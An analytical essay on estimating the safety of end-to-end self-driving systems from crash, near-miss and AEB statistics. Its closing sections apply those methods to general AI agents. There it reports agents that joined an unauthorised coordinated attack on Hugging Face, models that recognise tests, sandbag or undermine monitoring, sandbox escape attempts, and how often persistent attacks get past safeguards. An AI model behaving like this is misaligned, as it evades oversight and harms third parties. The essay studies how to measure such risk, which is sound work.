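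### Where the initial confidence could come from

For an end-to-end policy, t is the hardest number to defend. In conventional engineering, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed the same verification and finding the fraction that turned out to be free of safety faults. Even if all of them were, it would take 29 such systems to show with 95% confidence that the fraction is at least 90%. Far fewer than 29 comparable end-to-end systems exist, and showing that one of them met the goal in the example would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death.

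Zhao and colleagues' preferred source is a separate safety layer that uses no machine learning and has a simple task, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a layer by conventional methods. But if the network alone would cause a death every million miles, justifying the goal in the example would require a layer that misses at most one in about 9,200 of the network's fatal errors. Showing this by testing would take about 27,500 representative errors without a miss. The layer also has to detect the danger, and a simple program may be no better than the network at spotting a pedestrian in poor light.

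Conservative Bayesian inference gives credit for a safety layer only as far as the layer's verification justifies. This source of credit is of little use for a system whose checks are themselves learned, as Wayve's Emergency Reflex appears to be.

Simulated driving and tests on recorded data are easier to obtain. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. Zhao and colleagues say that simulated driving without failures would strengthen the initial belief, but only "to the extent that such simulations can be trusted". The developer also has to keep the test scenes out of training, since a network may handle scenes it was trained on better than new ones.

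The initial belief could also come from data on earlier releases, since Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on growth-model forecasts. The assessor would first have to correct the intervention records for needless takeovers and missed hazards. The forecasting model would also need a record of being right about 99% of the time when it was 99% sure, which researchers have rarely checked. An assessor could instead rely on their confidence that an update did no harm. After 69 million clean miles on the old release, the new one would still need about 19 million more if the assessor is 99% sure the update did no harm, and about 170 million if they are 80% sure.

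Each of these sources requires a good deal of judgement. Salako and Muhammad propose formal elicitation, in which experts review the evidence and say, for example, how surprised they would be by various failures. NUREG-1150, an American study of nuclear risk, used such methods to estimate quantities for which there was too little data. Elicitation opens the experts' reasoning to challenge, but they can still share a mistaken confidence in a new technology.

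Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend repeating the calculation with other defensible values of t. After 69 million clean miles, a t of 0.9 gives 95% confidence, 0.8 gives 89% and 0.5 gives 68%. For an end-to-end system that nobody can inspect, it is hard to see what would justify 0.9 over 0.5 when the goal is as strict as a hundredth of the human death rate. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues wrote that finding support for strong enough beliefs "remains an unsolved problem".

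It is unclear whether any developer or regulator uses CBI to assess driving systems. The vehicle examples come from researchers, who assumed the beliefs for illustration. In their 2021 templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues call methods for calculating confidence in a safety case "very much a research topic". They expect that in many cases assessors will instead work on each doubt until they judge that it no longer matters. A developer could still publish a CBI calculation in its safety case, with t, ε and the evidence for both, so that reviewers could see how much of the final confidence came from the road test.

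## Estimating crash rates from near-misses

Conservative Bayesian inference gets more out of a road test by adding the assessor's prior beliefs. Another approach is to replace crash counts with surrogate safety measures, which are more frequent events such as hard braking or near-misses. In Tesla's North American data for 2025, cars on FSD triggered automatic emergency braking (AEB) 67,434 times, about 177 times as often as they had a major collision. Chance has little effect on a count that large, so surrogates could greatly reduce the driving a test needs, provided they predict crash rates.

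### What a surrogate has to measure

The best-known surrogate is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would touch if neither changed speed or direction. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second, the TTC is 2 seconds. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses a two-dimensional version for junctions, where paths cross. This version projects lines from each vehicle's corners along the direction of relative motion, finds the shortest distance at which a line meets the other vehicle, and divides that distance by the vehicles' relative speed.

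Hard braking and AEB are cruder because they record a reaction to danger, but almost any modern car can log them.

A surrogate can show whether FSD is safer than human driving only if it rises and falls with crash risk and a given number of events corresponds to the same risk for both. Suppose human drivers have one crash for every 400 AEB activations and FSD has one for every 200. FSD could then trigger AEB half as often as humans do and still crash just as often.

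The first condition often holds. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking by cars using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. In both states, segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers adjusted for features such as road type and ramps. At one California freeway merge with over 80 crashes in ten years, drivers braked hard more than 70 times as often as on the state's average freeway.

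But the strength of the relationship varied greatly between states. If the model uses natural logarithms, a road with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia and only 1.4% more in California. If the relationship differs this much between human drivers in two American states, it could easily differ between humans and a neural network too. The study also compares places, and a measure that identifies dangerous junctions may not identify dangerous drivers. Li and colleagues cite an earlier principle that a surrogate should have similar causes to the crashes it replaces, and a correlation alone can't establish that it does.

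### From near-misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory (EVT) estimates how often near-misses become crashes without using any crash data. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of river levels. For driving, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a measure that has a known value at contact. TTC is zero when two vehicles touch. Analysts reverse its sign so that larger values are more dangerous, which turns 2 seconds into −2.
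2. Take the most dangerous moment of each encounter, and keep only the encounters beyond a threshold, such as −1.5 seconds.
3. Fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to how far each of these near-misses went past the threshold.
4. Extend the curve to zero to estimate the probability that a near-miss ends in contact.

That probability is

P = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where d is the distance from the threshold to contact, here 1.5 seconds. The scale, σ, describes how far near-misses typically go past the threshold. The shape, ξ, describes how quickly the more extreme ones die out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−d/σ). Multiplying P by the number of near-misses per mile gives the crash rate.

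The generalized Pareto distribution is a reasonable choice because the extremes of many distributions approach it as the threshold rises. Some researchers instead take the most dangerous moment in each block of time and fit a related distribution.

Suppose a fleet has a near-miss every 1,000 miles, with a scale of 0.25 seconds. The estimate then depends on the shape:

| Shape (ξ) | Probability that a near-miss becomes a crash | Miles per crash |
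|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | No crashes predicted |
| −0.1 | 0.0001 | 9.5 million |
| 0 | 0.0025 | 400,000 |
| +0.1 | 0.009 | 110,000 |

Raising the shape parameter from −0.1 to +0.1 increases the crash probability nearly 90-fold. At −0.2, the model implies that the TTC can never fall below 0.25 seconds, so the crash probability is zero.

These curves are similar over the range of the data. With shapes of −0.1, 0 and +0.1, about 11, 14 and 16 of every 100 near-misses would have a TTC below 1 second, and chance could easily produce such differences. When the true shape is near zero, estimating it to within 0.1 requires about 400 near-misses.

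Analysts could get more near-misses by loosening the threshold, but this would also include ordinary driving, which may follow a different curve. Liu and colleagues look for a threshold beyond which the fitted parameters stop changing. In one of their simulations, that threshold was 1.1 seconds.

### How the estimates compare with real crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko developed the first concrete extreme value theory (EVT) model linking dangerous events to crashes, according to *NsBM-GAT* (2025), a paper on crash prediction. In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), they measured how narrowly vehicles on crossing paths missed each other at 12 signalised intersections. At seven of them, the estimated number of crashes fell within the confidence interval around the recorded number.

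Åsljung and colleagues (2017) used data from ordinary human driving to explore how extreme value theory (EVT) could be applied to autonomous vehicles. Reviewing this work in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) report that the estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed far less driving than a conventional test, but depended heavily on the chosen measure of danger. The agreement supports using EVT for human drivers, but a neural network's crashes may develop differently.

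Liu and colleagues tested EVT against police records for five intersections in Leeds. They simulated five hours of traffic at each one, using a neural network trained to imitate human drivers, and estimated yearly crashes from the simulated near-misses. When they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, all five estimates fell within the 95% intervals around the real crash rates.

This is weaker support than it seems. The five intersections had a total of only 17 crashes in three years, so the intervals are very wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have been right for all five. The researchers also treated a weekday rush hour as typical of all of a year's 8,760 hours, which should make the estimates too high. Their formula, as printed, does not multiply by the number of near-misses, which should make the estimates too low.

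When they pooled the five hours, which should have made the estimates more precise, only three of the five estimates fell within the intervals. At one intersection with two real crashes in three years, the estimate was zero because the fitted curve ended at a TTC of about 0.2 seconds. Counting simulated crashes directly was even less accurate. At another intersection, 27 crashes in five simulated hours implied 47,304 a year, compared with 2.7 real crashes a year. The network reproduced near-misses much better than crashes, probably because its training data contained so few crashes.

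*Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) compares EVT estimates with 36 recorded crashes at nine sites. One formula gave an estimate of 388,392 crashes, and the researchers preferred another that came much closer to the recorded number. They could reject the first estimate because they had crash records. An assessor of a new driving system might have no such records, and would then find a smaller error hard to spot.

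*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that surrogates can reliably rank situations by severity but can't reliably measure absolute risk, and that EVT's assumptions about the shape of the tail are hard to verify. The results from Leeds and from the pedestrian study fit that view. Even a ranking may be wrong if the two groups drive differently.

### Tesla's near-misses and collisions

Tesla's European dossier reports AEB activations and collisions over the same miles, so it can be used to test a surrogate on an end-to-end system. Tesla argues that AEB intervenes only when a crash is likely, so fewer activations mean fewer dangerous situations. The table compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, in North America from January to October 2025.

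| Road class | AEB activations per million miles: FSD | Manual | AEB ratio | Major-collision ratio | Minor-collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 31 | 119 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Arterial | 34 | 176 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Urban collector | 44 | 231 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Local access | 56 | 344 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

On every class of road, the benefit looks larger when measured by AEB than by collisions. Local roads have the best AEB ratio but the worst ratio for both kinds of collision. Chance could have affected that ranking, since there were only 49 major collisions on FSD on local roads. But chance doesn't explain the gap between the two measures there, because the interval for the major-collision ratio starts at 0.45, nearly three times the AEB ratio.

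An analyst without collision data for FSD would have greatly overestimated its benefit. Manually driven cars had one major collision for every 300 to 560 AEB activations, depending on the road. Applying those figures to FSD's activations predicts about 160 major collisions, but FSD had 382.

Cars on FSD had fewer collisions per mile, as their lower rate of AEB activations suggested. The agreement between the two rates is not independent evidence that FSD caused the reduction, because both would also be lower if drivers chose easier conditions for FSD.

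One likely reason for the gap is that FSD's braking prevents AEB from triggering. If the car ahead stops suddenly, a distracted human may not brake until AEB does, whereas FSD will usually have started braking already. That can be a real benefit. But FSD might also brake hard just early enough to keep AEB from activating, and the near-miss would then go uncounted even though it was almost as close.

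Tesla's data on hard braking can't show how often cars on FSD stop at the last moment. Off highways, these cars slowed by more than 3 metres per second squared about 70 times as often as they triggered automatic emergency braking. A few hundred last-moment stops per million miles would barely change that hard-braking total. Tesla could instead compare the lowest time to collision in each encounter, regardless of who or what applied the brakes.

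Another explanation is more favourable to FSD. AEB mainly responds to obstacles the car is about to hit, while the collision count also includes cases where someone else hits the Tesla. After adjustment for road class, FSD had 78% fewer AEB activations and 49% fewer major collisions. Both figures would be consistent if FSD had no effect on 37% of the collisions expected under manual driving and prevented 78% of the rest. That is plausible, although the share it couldn't influence would have to range from about 14% on arterials to 52% on local roads. Separate figures for frontal collisions would help test this.

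Some of the activations in manual driving may also have been harmless, for example when an attentive driver squeezed past a parked car. A more cautious system would avoid many of these without preventing any crashes. This could explain why the gap is largest on local roads, where people often manoeuvre in tight spaces.

For lane changes, AEB activations understate FSD's advantage. On highways, FSD had 18% as many AEB activations per lane change as manual drivers but only 1% as many minor collisions. On other roads, the figures were 21% and 5%. Analysts can't correct AEB figures with one fixed factor, because in the fleet data they exaggerate FSD's advantage.

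The apparent benefit also depends on which surrogate is used. On non-highway roads in North America between June and September 2025, cars on FSD had 83% fewer episodes of strong acceleration per mile, 81% fewer of hard braking and 55% fewer of hard cornering. Tesla used a threshold of 3 metres per second squared for all three. Tesla supports these measures with research on human drivers, for whom harsh driving can be a sign of late reactions or frustration, but a network that drives gently can still fail to detect a red light.

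Horn use also fell by 81%, but the driver has to press the horn, so the drop may only reflect people honking less when they are not driving.

On local roads, Tesla's European test cars using FSD triggered AEB 37 times in about 54,000 miles, or 1.05 times as often per mile as manually driven customer cars. On the other classes of road, the ratio was between 0.03 and 0.30. Tesla points out that the local-road sample is small and mixes software versions.

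If the 37 activations were independent, the interval for the ratio would be 0.74 to 1.44. But the daily counts varied about six times as much as a Poisson model predicts, which widens the interval to roughly 0.5 to 2.3. Even the lower end is about three times the North American ratio of 0.16, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The drivers may explain part of it. Tesla trains its European test drivers to give as little input as possible, and says that the results therefore show FSD's "true performance". American customers may more often take over before AEB activates. If so, their figures make the network look better than it is. But this can't be the full explanation, because the European ratios were lower than the American ones on highways and arterials.

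Among Tesla's European customers, the apparent benefit of FSD was again larger when measured by AEB activations than by collisions. The trade site EVwire reports 13.8 times fewer AEB activations with FSD and 4.1 times fewer collisions.

### How takeovers hide the closest calls

EVT relies on the most dangerous near-misses, and those are the ones a supervising driver tries to prevent. In the example with a shape of zero, about 18 of every 1,000 near-misses would reach a TTC below 0.5 seconds, and two or three of those would become crashes. If drivers always take over before the TTC falls that low, the record has no values below 0.5 seconds, and an analyst may fit a curve that ends there and conclude that crashes are impossible.

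That conclusion might be nearly right for the car and an attentive driver together, but it is wrong for the network alone. It can also be wrong for the car and driver together if drivers are sometimes distracted, because how they drive when attentive is weak evidence of what happens when they look away.

Statisticians call observations that end early censored, and the usual methods for handling them assume that the reason for stopping is unrelated to what would have happened next. Drivers often take over because they expect a crash, so this assumption fails in the cases that matter most. Replaying the takeovers in simulation could supply the missing outcomes, but any simulation errors would then affect the tail of the curve.

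Driverless cars avoid the problem because no one is in the driver's seat to intervene during a near-miss. Tesla's robotaxis had driven 3.1 million miles without a driver by mid-October 2026, which would give 3,100 near-misses at a rate of one per 1,000 miles. If the shape parameter were the only uncertainty and its true value were zero, that would be enough to estimate the crash probability in the example to within a factor of about two. Tesla's collision count over the same distance is much less informative, so publishing the near-misses would be worthwhile even if EVT gave only a rough estimate.

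### Failures without a near-miss

EVT also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near-misses in the data. This is often reasonable for human drivers, who may notice a hazard late and brake just in time one day and slightly too late another. But a network that fails to detect a pedestrian may not brake at all. It could drive normally for a long time and then hit someone at full speed, without increasingly close calls beforehand.

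Suppose ordinary near-misses follow the curve with a shape of −0.1, which predicts about 0.1 crashes per million miles. Suppose also that the network fails to detect an object in its path once every million miles, and always hits it. The true crash rate is then about 1.1 per million miles, more than ten times the estimate. A test of 100,000 miles would provide about 100 ordinary near-misses, but would have a 90% chance of including no detection failures.

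The car's own records may omit some near-misses. If its perception system never detected a pedestrian, the log contains no time-to-collision for that encounter. Automatic emergency braking may also fail to react if it relies on the same cameras. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes work by Anis and colleagues that estimates crash risk in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from autonomous vehicles' perception data. Other researchers in the review use drones or fixed cameras, which could record a pedestrian the car missed.

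Such outside observation partly answers the objection. An object that the network fails to detect won't always be in the car's path. For every undetected pedestrian the car hits, it may pass several others closely without slowing down. If independent sensors record those passes, analysts can include them in the near-miss data or study them separately as detection failures.

Developers could also measure how close the system came to an error, rather than how close the car came to a crash. Betschinske and colleagues describe two proposals for doing this in emergency braking systems. Both would use EVT to estimate how often the brakes activate wrongly, and both need data from inside the system. An end-to-end policy that outputs only a path may have no obvious equivalent to this data, although a developer could try using the extra outputs that engineers add for debugging.

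Surrogates may be more useful for detecting a bad release than for estimating its crash rate. At FSD's 2025 rate of about 35 AEB activations per million miles, detecting a 20% increase would take about 12 million miles on each release, if activations were independent. Detecting the same increase in major collisions would take 2.2 billion miles. If the variance of AEB counts were 13 times what a Poisson model predicts, as it was for FSD's daily highway counts, detecting the AEB increase would take about 160 million miles. The whole fleet could still drive that far in four days at its November 2026 pace.

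A sudden rise in AEB activations would be a good reason for Tesla to pause a release and investigate. No rise would be weaker evidence that the release is safe, because a new network might brake earlier in ordinary traffic but fail to detect pedestrians more often.

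## Driving statistics as a model for evidence about general AI agents

A general AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, for example by running code, searching the web or sending email. Like an end-to-end driving policy, it is a trained network with few written rules to inspect, so its developers also need evidence from how it behaves in use. Carmakers' counts of miles and crashes are an obvious template for collecting that evidence.

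### Safety cases for frontier AI

So far, AI researchers have borrowed safety cases from other industries more than crash-rate statistics. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the safety assurance researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan note that Buhl and colleagues cited autonomous vehicles as a precedent, and they criticize how AI researchers have adapted the method. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that no developer of frontier AI (the most capable models) had published a safety case as of January 2025.

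In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. But it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and thinks they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This concern is stronger for agents than for cars, because a retrained driving network may fail in new ways but is still driving, whereas a more capable agent is also given new kinds of work.

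OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases into its own process by November. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines cover only training, not use by employees or customers. Most of the relevant experience would accumulate during such use.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests research on how to use safety performance indicators to update confidence in a safety case after deployment. UL 4600 already calls for developers of self-driving cars to monitor such indicators.

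### Choosing a unit of exposure

An incident rate needs a denominator, and agents have no natural unit like the mile. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used several units. It sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by customers' agents. For Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, it also counted turns (the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts) and whole sessions. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people.

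The choice of unit can make an agent look safer. Suppose an agent makes 5 harmful errors in 1,000 sessions, with 20 turns per session and 10 tool calls per turn. That is one error every 200 sessions, 4,000 turns or 40,000 tool calls. If the next version needs twice as many tool calls for the same work and still makes 5 errors, its error rate per tool call halves, although users are no safer.

Turns have a similar problem because their length varies so much. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, while one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. Sessions would often be a better unit, but Anthropic can't reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions. Outside its own products, it can count only tool calls.

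Developers could count opportunities for a particular harm instead of all tool calls, much as a carmaker could count red lights instead of miles. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls do something irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A million tool calls would then include about 8,000 irreversible actions. If none of the million caused harm, the rule of three would put the rate of harm below one in 333,000 tool calls, but only below one in 2,700 irreversible actions. The second figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent send email.

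### What a clean record would show

The rule of three implies that an agent that completes 3,000 independent tasks without an incident has an incident rate below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies the same formula to cars and then doubles the required distance as a safety factor. The same doubling for an agent would require 6,000 tasks.

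For a popular agent, an incident rate of 1 in 1,000 is a weak guarantee. At a million tasks a day, it would allow 1,000 incidents a day. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take 3 million tasks without an incident, which the agent would complete in three days. Agents can therefore accumulate exposure even faster than Tesla's fleet.

Incidents are harder to detect in an agent's tasks than in driving. An airbag deployment leaves a record, but an agent that copies a confidential file to the wrong place may do nothing that its user notices. If monitoring detects only half of all incidents, 3,000 tasks without a detected incident give an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the incident rate. OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most settings, so it could produce such counts, but it would also have to publish how many incidents its monitors miss.

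An agent's safety record also depends on its safeguards. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and relies more on their alignment (whether they act as people intend) after release. A clean record in training is evidence about the model inside that sandbox, and the sandbox itself may have prevented incidents.

### Credit for the person who approves

Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can switch this off. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. A single incident rate for all these sessions would mix supervised and unsupervised work, like a crash rate that combined Level 2 and Level 4 miles.

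Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, propose levels of autonomy for agents, inspired by other industries. They score the code that runs an agent for its impact and for how much human oversight it allows. Developers could publish exposure and incidents for each level.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent, but they may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more corrections. Among customers' agents, 87% of the tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. Both figures may be too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

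Most interruptions of agents, like most driver takeovers, seem to have little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

A user's refusal of an agent's proposed action is better evidence than a driver's takeover, because the log contains the exact action the agent proposed. If users refused 95 harmful actions and approved 5, then without the approval step the agent would have carried out all 100, 20 times as many as it did. Engineers can sometimes run a refused command in an isolated copy of the system to see its effects. They would still have to separate the harmful proposals from the many harmless ones that users refused for other reasons.

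### Severity and incident reports

Tesla's categories of major and minor collisions are crude, but they let people compare similar events. AI developers have defined the most severe harms more clearly than lesser ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The count of such events would ideally stay at zero, so a useful scale also needs levels for unauthorised access, deleted data and small financial losses.

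In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants developers to count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would give analysts many more events to study, but they would need to check how those events relate to actual harm, as with near-misses on the road.

The worst case is a larger problem. A car crash rarely kills more than a few people, so a crash count is a good guide to total harm. An agent with broad access could do far more damage in one incident than in all its earlier ones together. Suppose an agent causes $1,000 of damage once every 1,000 tasks, and $10 billion once every billion tasks. The small incidents cost an average of $1 per task and the large ones $10. Over 100 million tasks, there would be about 100,000 small incidents and a 90% chance of no large one. If no large one occurred, anyone relying on the record would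 estimate the average cost at $1 per task instead of $11.

Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction about damage during AI training. He would accept some expected interference with other people's systems if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did, but he considers potentially unbounded damage a very different situation.

Incident reporting for agents is at an early stage. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The public list later grew to nine reports. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* reports that the list does not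 include every case OpenAI has investigated, and that OpenAI publishes cases according to severity. Nobody can calculate an incident rate from such a list, or tell whether a longer list means worse models or better detection.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act, including the duty to report critical safety incidents. NHTSA's experience with driver assistance suggests that regulators should collect data on exposure, meaning how much the systems are used, along with incident reports from the start.

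### Human baselines and changing tasks

RAND could compare autonomous cars with human drivers because governments had counted road deaths for decades. There is no comparable national record of how often office workers email the wrong customer or delete a database.

A developer could create a baseline for a narrow kind of work by randomly assigning tasks to people and agents, then having reviewers check the results without knowing who did them. Suppose people make a serious error in 1 task per 1,000 and the agent in 0.8 per 1,000. With RAND's 5% false-pass rate and 80% power, the formula for comparing two groups gives about 278,000 tasks per group. The agent might finish its share quickly, but at an hour per task, the people's share would take about 150 person-years of work. Comparing rates of more common errors would take far fewer tasks.

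The baseline would also go out of date. Anthropic says users may be attempting more ambitious tasks over time, and the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If a new model is twice as reliable on any given task but people give it harder work, its incident rate could stay the same or rise.

Longer tasks also add new risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that persistent models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not captured and paused access. An earlier model's record on short tasks would have been poor evidence about these failures.

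### Agents that fail together

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and agents can violate that assumption more severely than cars running the same network. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) described an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, which they coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

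These 1,200 agents influenced one another, so they were not independent trials. Another 1,200 in the same situation might all behave well, or nearly all attack, depending on what the first few wrote on the board. An analyst who treated them as independent would estimate that an agent joins an attack 58% of the time, with an interval of about 56% to 61%, which is too narrow.

Statisticians handle such clusters by calculating an effective sample size,

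n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of agents, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same group. Suppose 3,000 agents complete their tasks without an incident in three groups of 1,000, and ρ is 0.1. The effective sample is only about 30, so as a rough guide the 95% limit is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, treats interaction between subsystems as a separate step. Developers first argue that each subsystem alone is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome, then that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one. For the second claim, the statistical unit should be a run of the whole group of agents. To support the claim that coordinated attacks occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, developers would need 3,000 independent runs without an attack. With 1,200 agents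 in each group, that would take 3.6 million agents.

### Misuse and recognised tests

Drivers seldom try to make their cars crash, but some users try to make agents cause harm. ailabwatch's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that training OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT Agent prevented bad outputs for 88% and 97% of the inputs in two test sets, and that a monitor caught 84% in another. If the 88% and 84% rates held in use and the two safeguards failed independently, about 2% of harmful requests would get past both. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would then have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

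The rate per request would therefore be low even though a persistent attacker usually succeeded. It could also rise suddenly if somebody published a new way around the safeguards. A developer can learn little about either problem from a clean record with ordinary users.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) is about systems that hide their capabilities and objectives while pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In a set of hypothetical safety cases, Anthropic considered a model that might, for all its developers knew, deliberately underperform on tests or undermine monitoring. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking how often models recognise tests, and for thresholds beyond which training cannot proceed.

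If a model recognises 90% of 3,000 test tasks as tests and behaves well on those only because it is being watched, only the other 300 provide evidence about its normal behaviour. If the developer can identify those 300, the upper limit on the model's failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

Car regulators have faced deliberate deception of this kind. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers helped expose this by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Records of real use are similarly valuable for agents, but could still miss a model that misbehaves only when it has an unusual opportunity, such as access to its own monitoring system.

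### What driving shows can be built

Despite these differences, driving is an encouraging precedent for the institutions that statistical evidence depends on. Tesla took its collision definitions from a federal regulation, NHTSA required crash reports, and RDW took part in an audit of Tesla's counts. Disputes over baselines also narrowed once people had data. Adjusting for road type shrank Tesla's apparent advantage over manual driving, and IIHS independently found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes as Waymo did.

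AI companies are starting to work on common definitions. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). It suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own. Because perplexity measures capability,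 it would not provide an incident rate even if all laboratories used a perfect common scale.

Outside investigation is further behind. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the work. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Redwood Research says nearly all their data came from 7–13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, because the earlier period was outside the scope agreed with OpenAI. The investigators could explain much of what happened, but outsiders still can't calculate how often groups of agents using such boards attack someone, because they don't know how many groups used them without doing so.

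### Claims about agents that counts could support

Error counts could support claims about a particular version of an agent doing a defined kind of work, with stated permissions and human checks. They could also show whether a new version makes more errors than the old one on the same tasks. Both uses require errors that are common enough to count and easy enough for reviewers to find.

Engineers could also test individual safeguards. If they plant 300 harmful actions of different kinds and a monitor catches them all, the rule of three puts the monitor's miss rate below 1 in 100 for actions like those. OpenAI already has its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes. Failed attempts are evidence that the sandbox can contain those models, but a more capable model might escape.

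The statistics are most useful when something outside the model limits the damage. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds, and separate software caps each one at $200. Auditors check 30,000 randomly chosen refunds and find none that the agent should have refused. If the errors are independent, the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and the expected loss is at most 2 cents per refund. If the agent also had the shop's bank passwords, the same audit would still bound the rate of wrong refunds, but it would no longer give a useful bound on the shop's losses.
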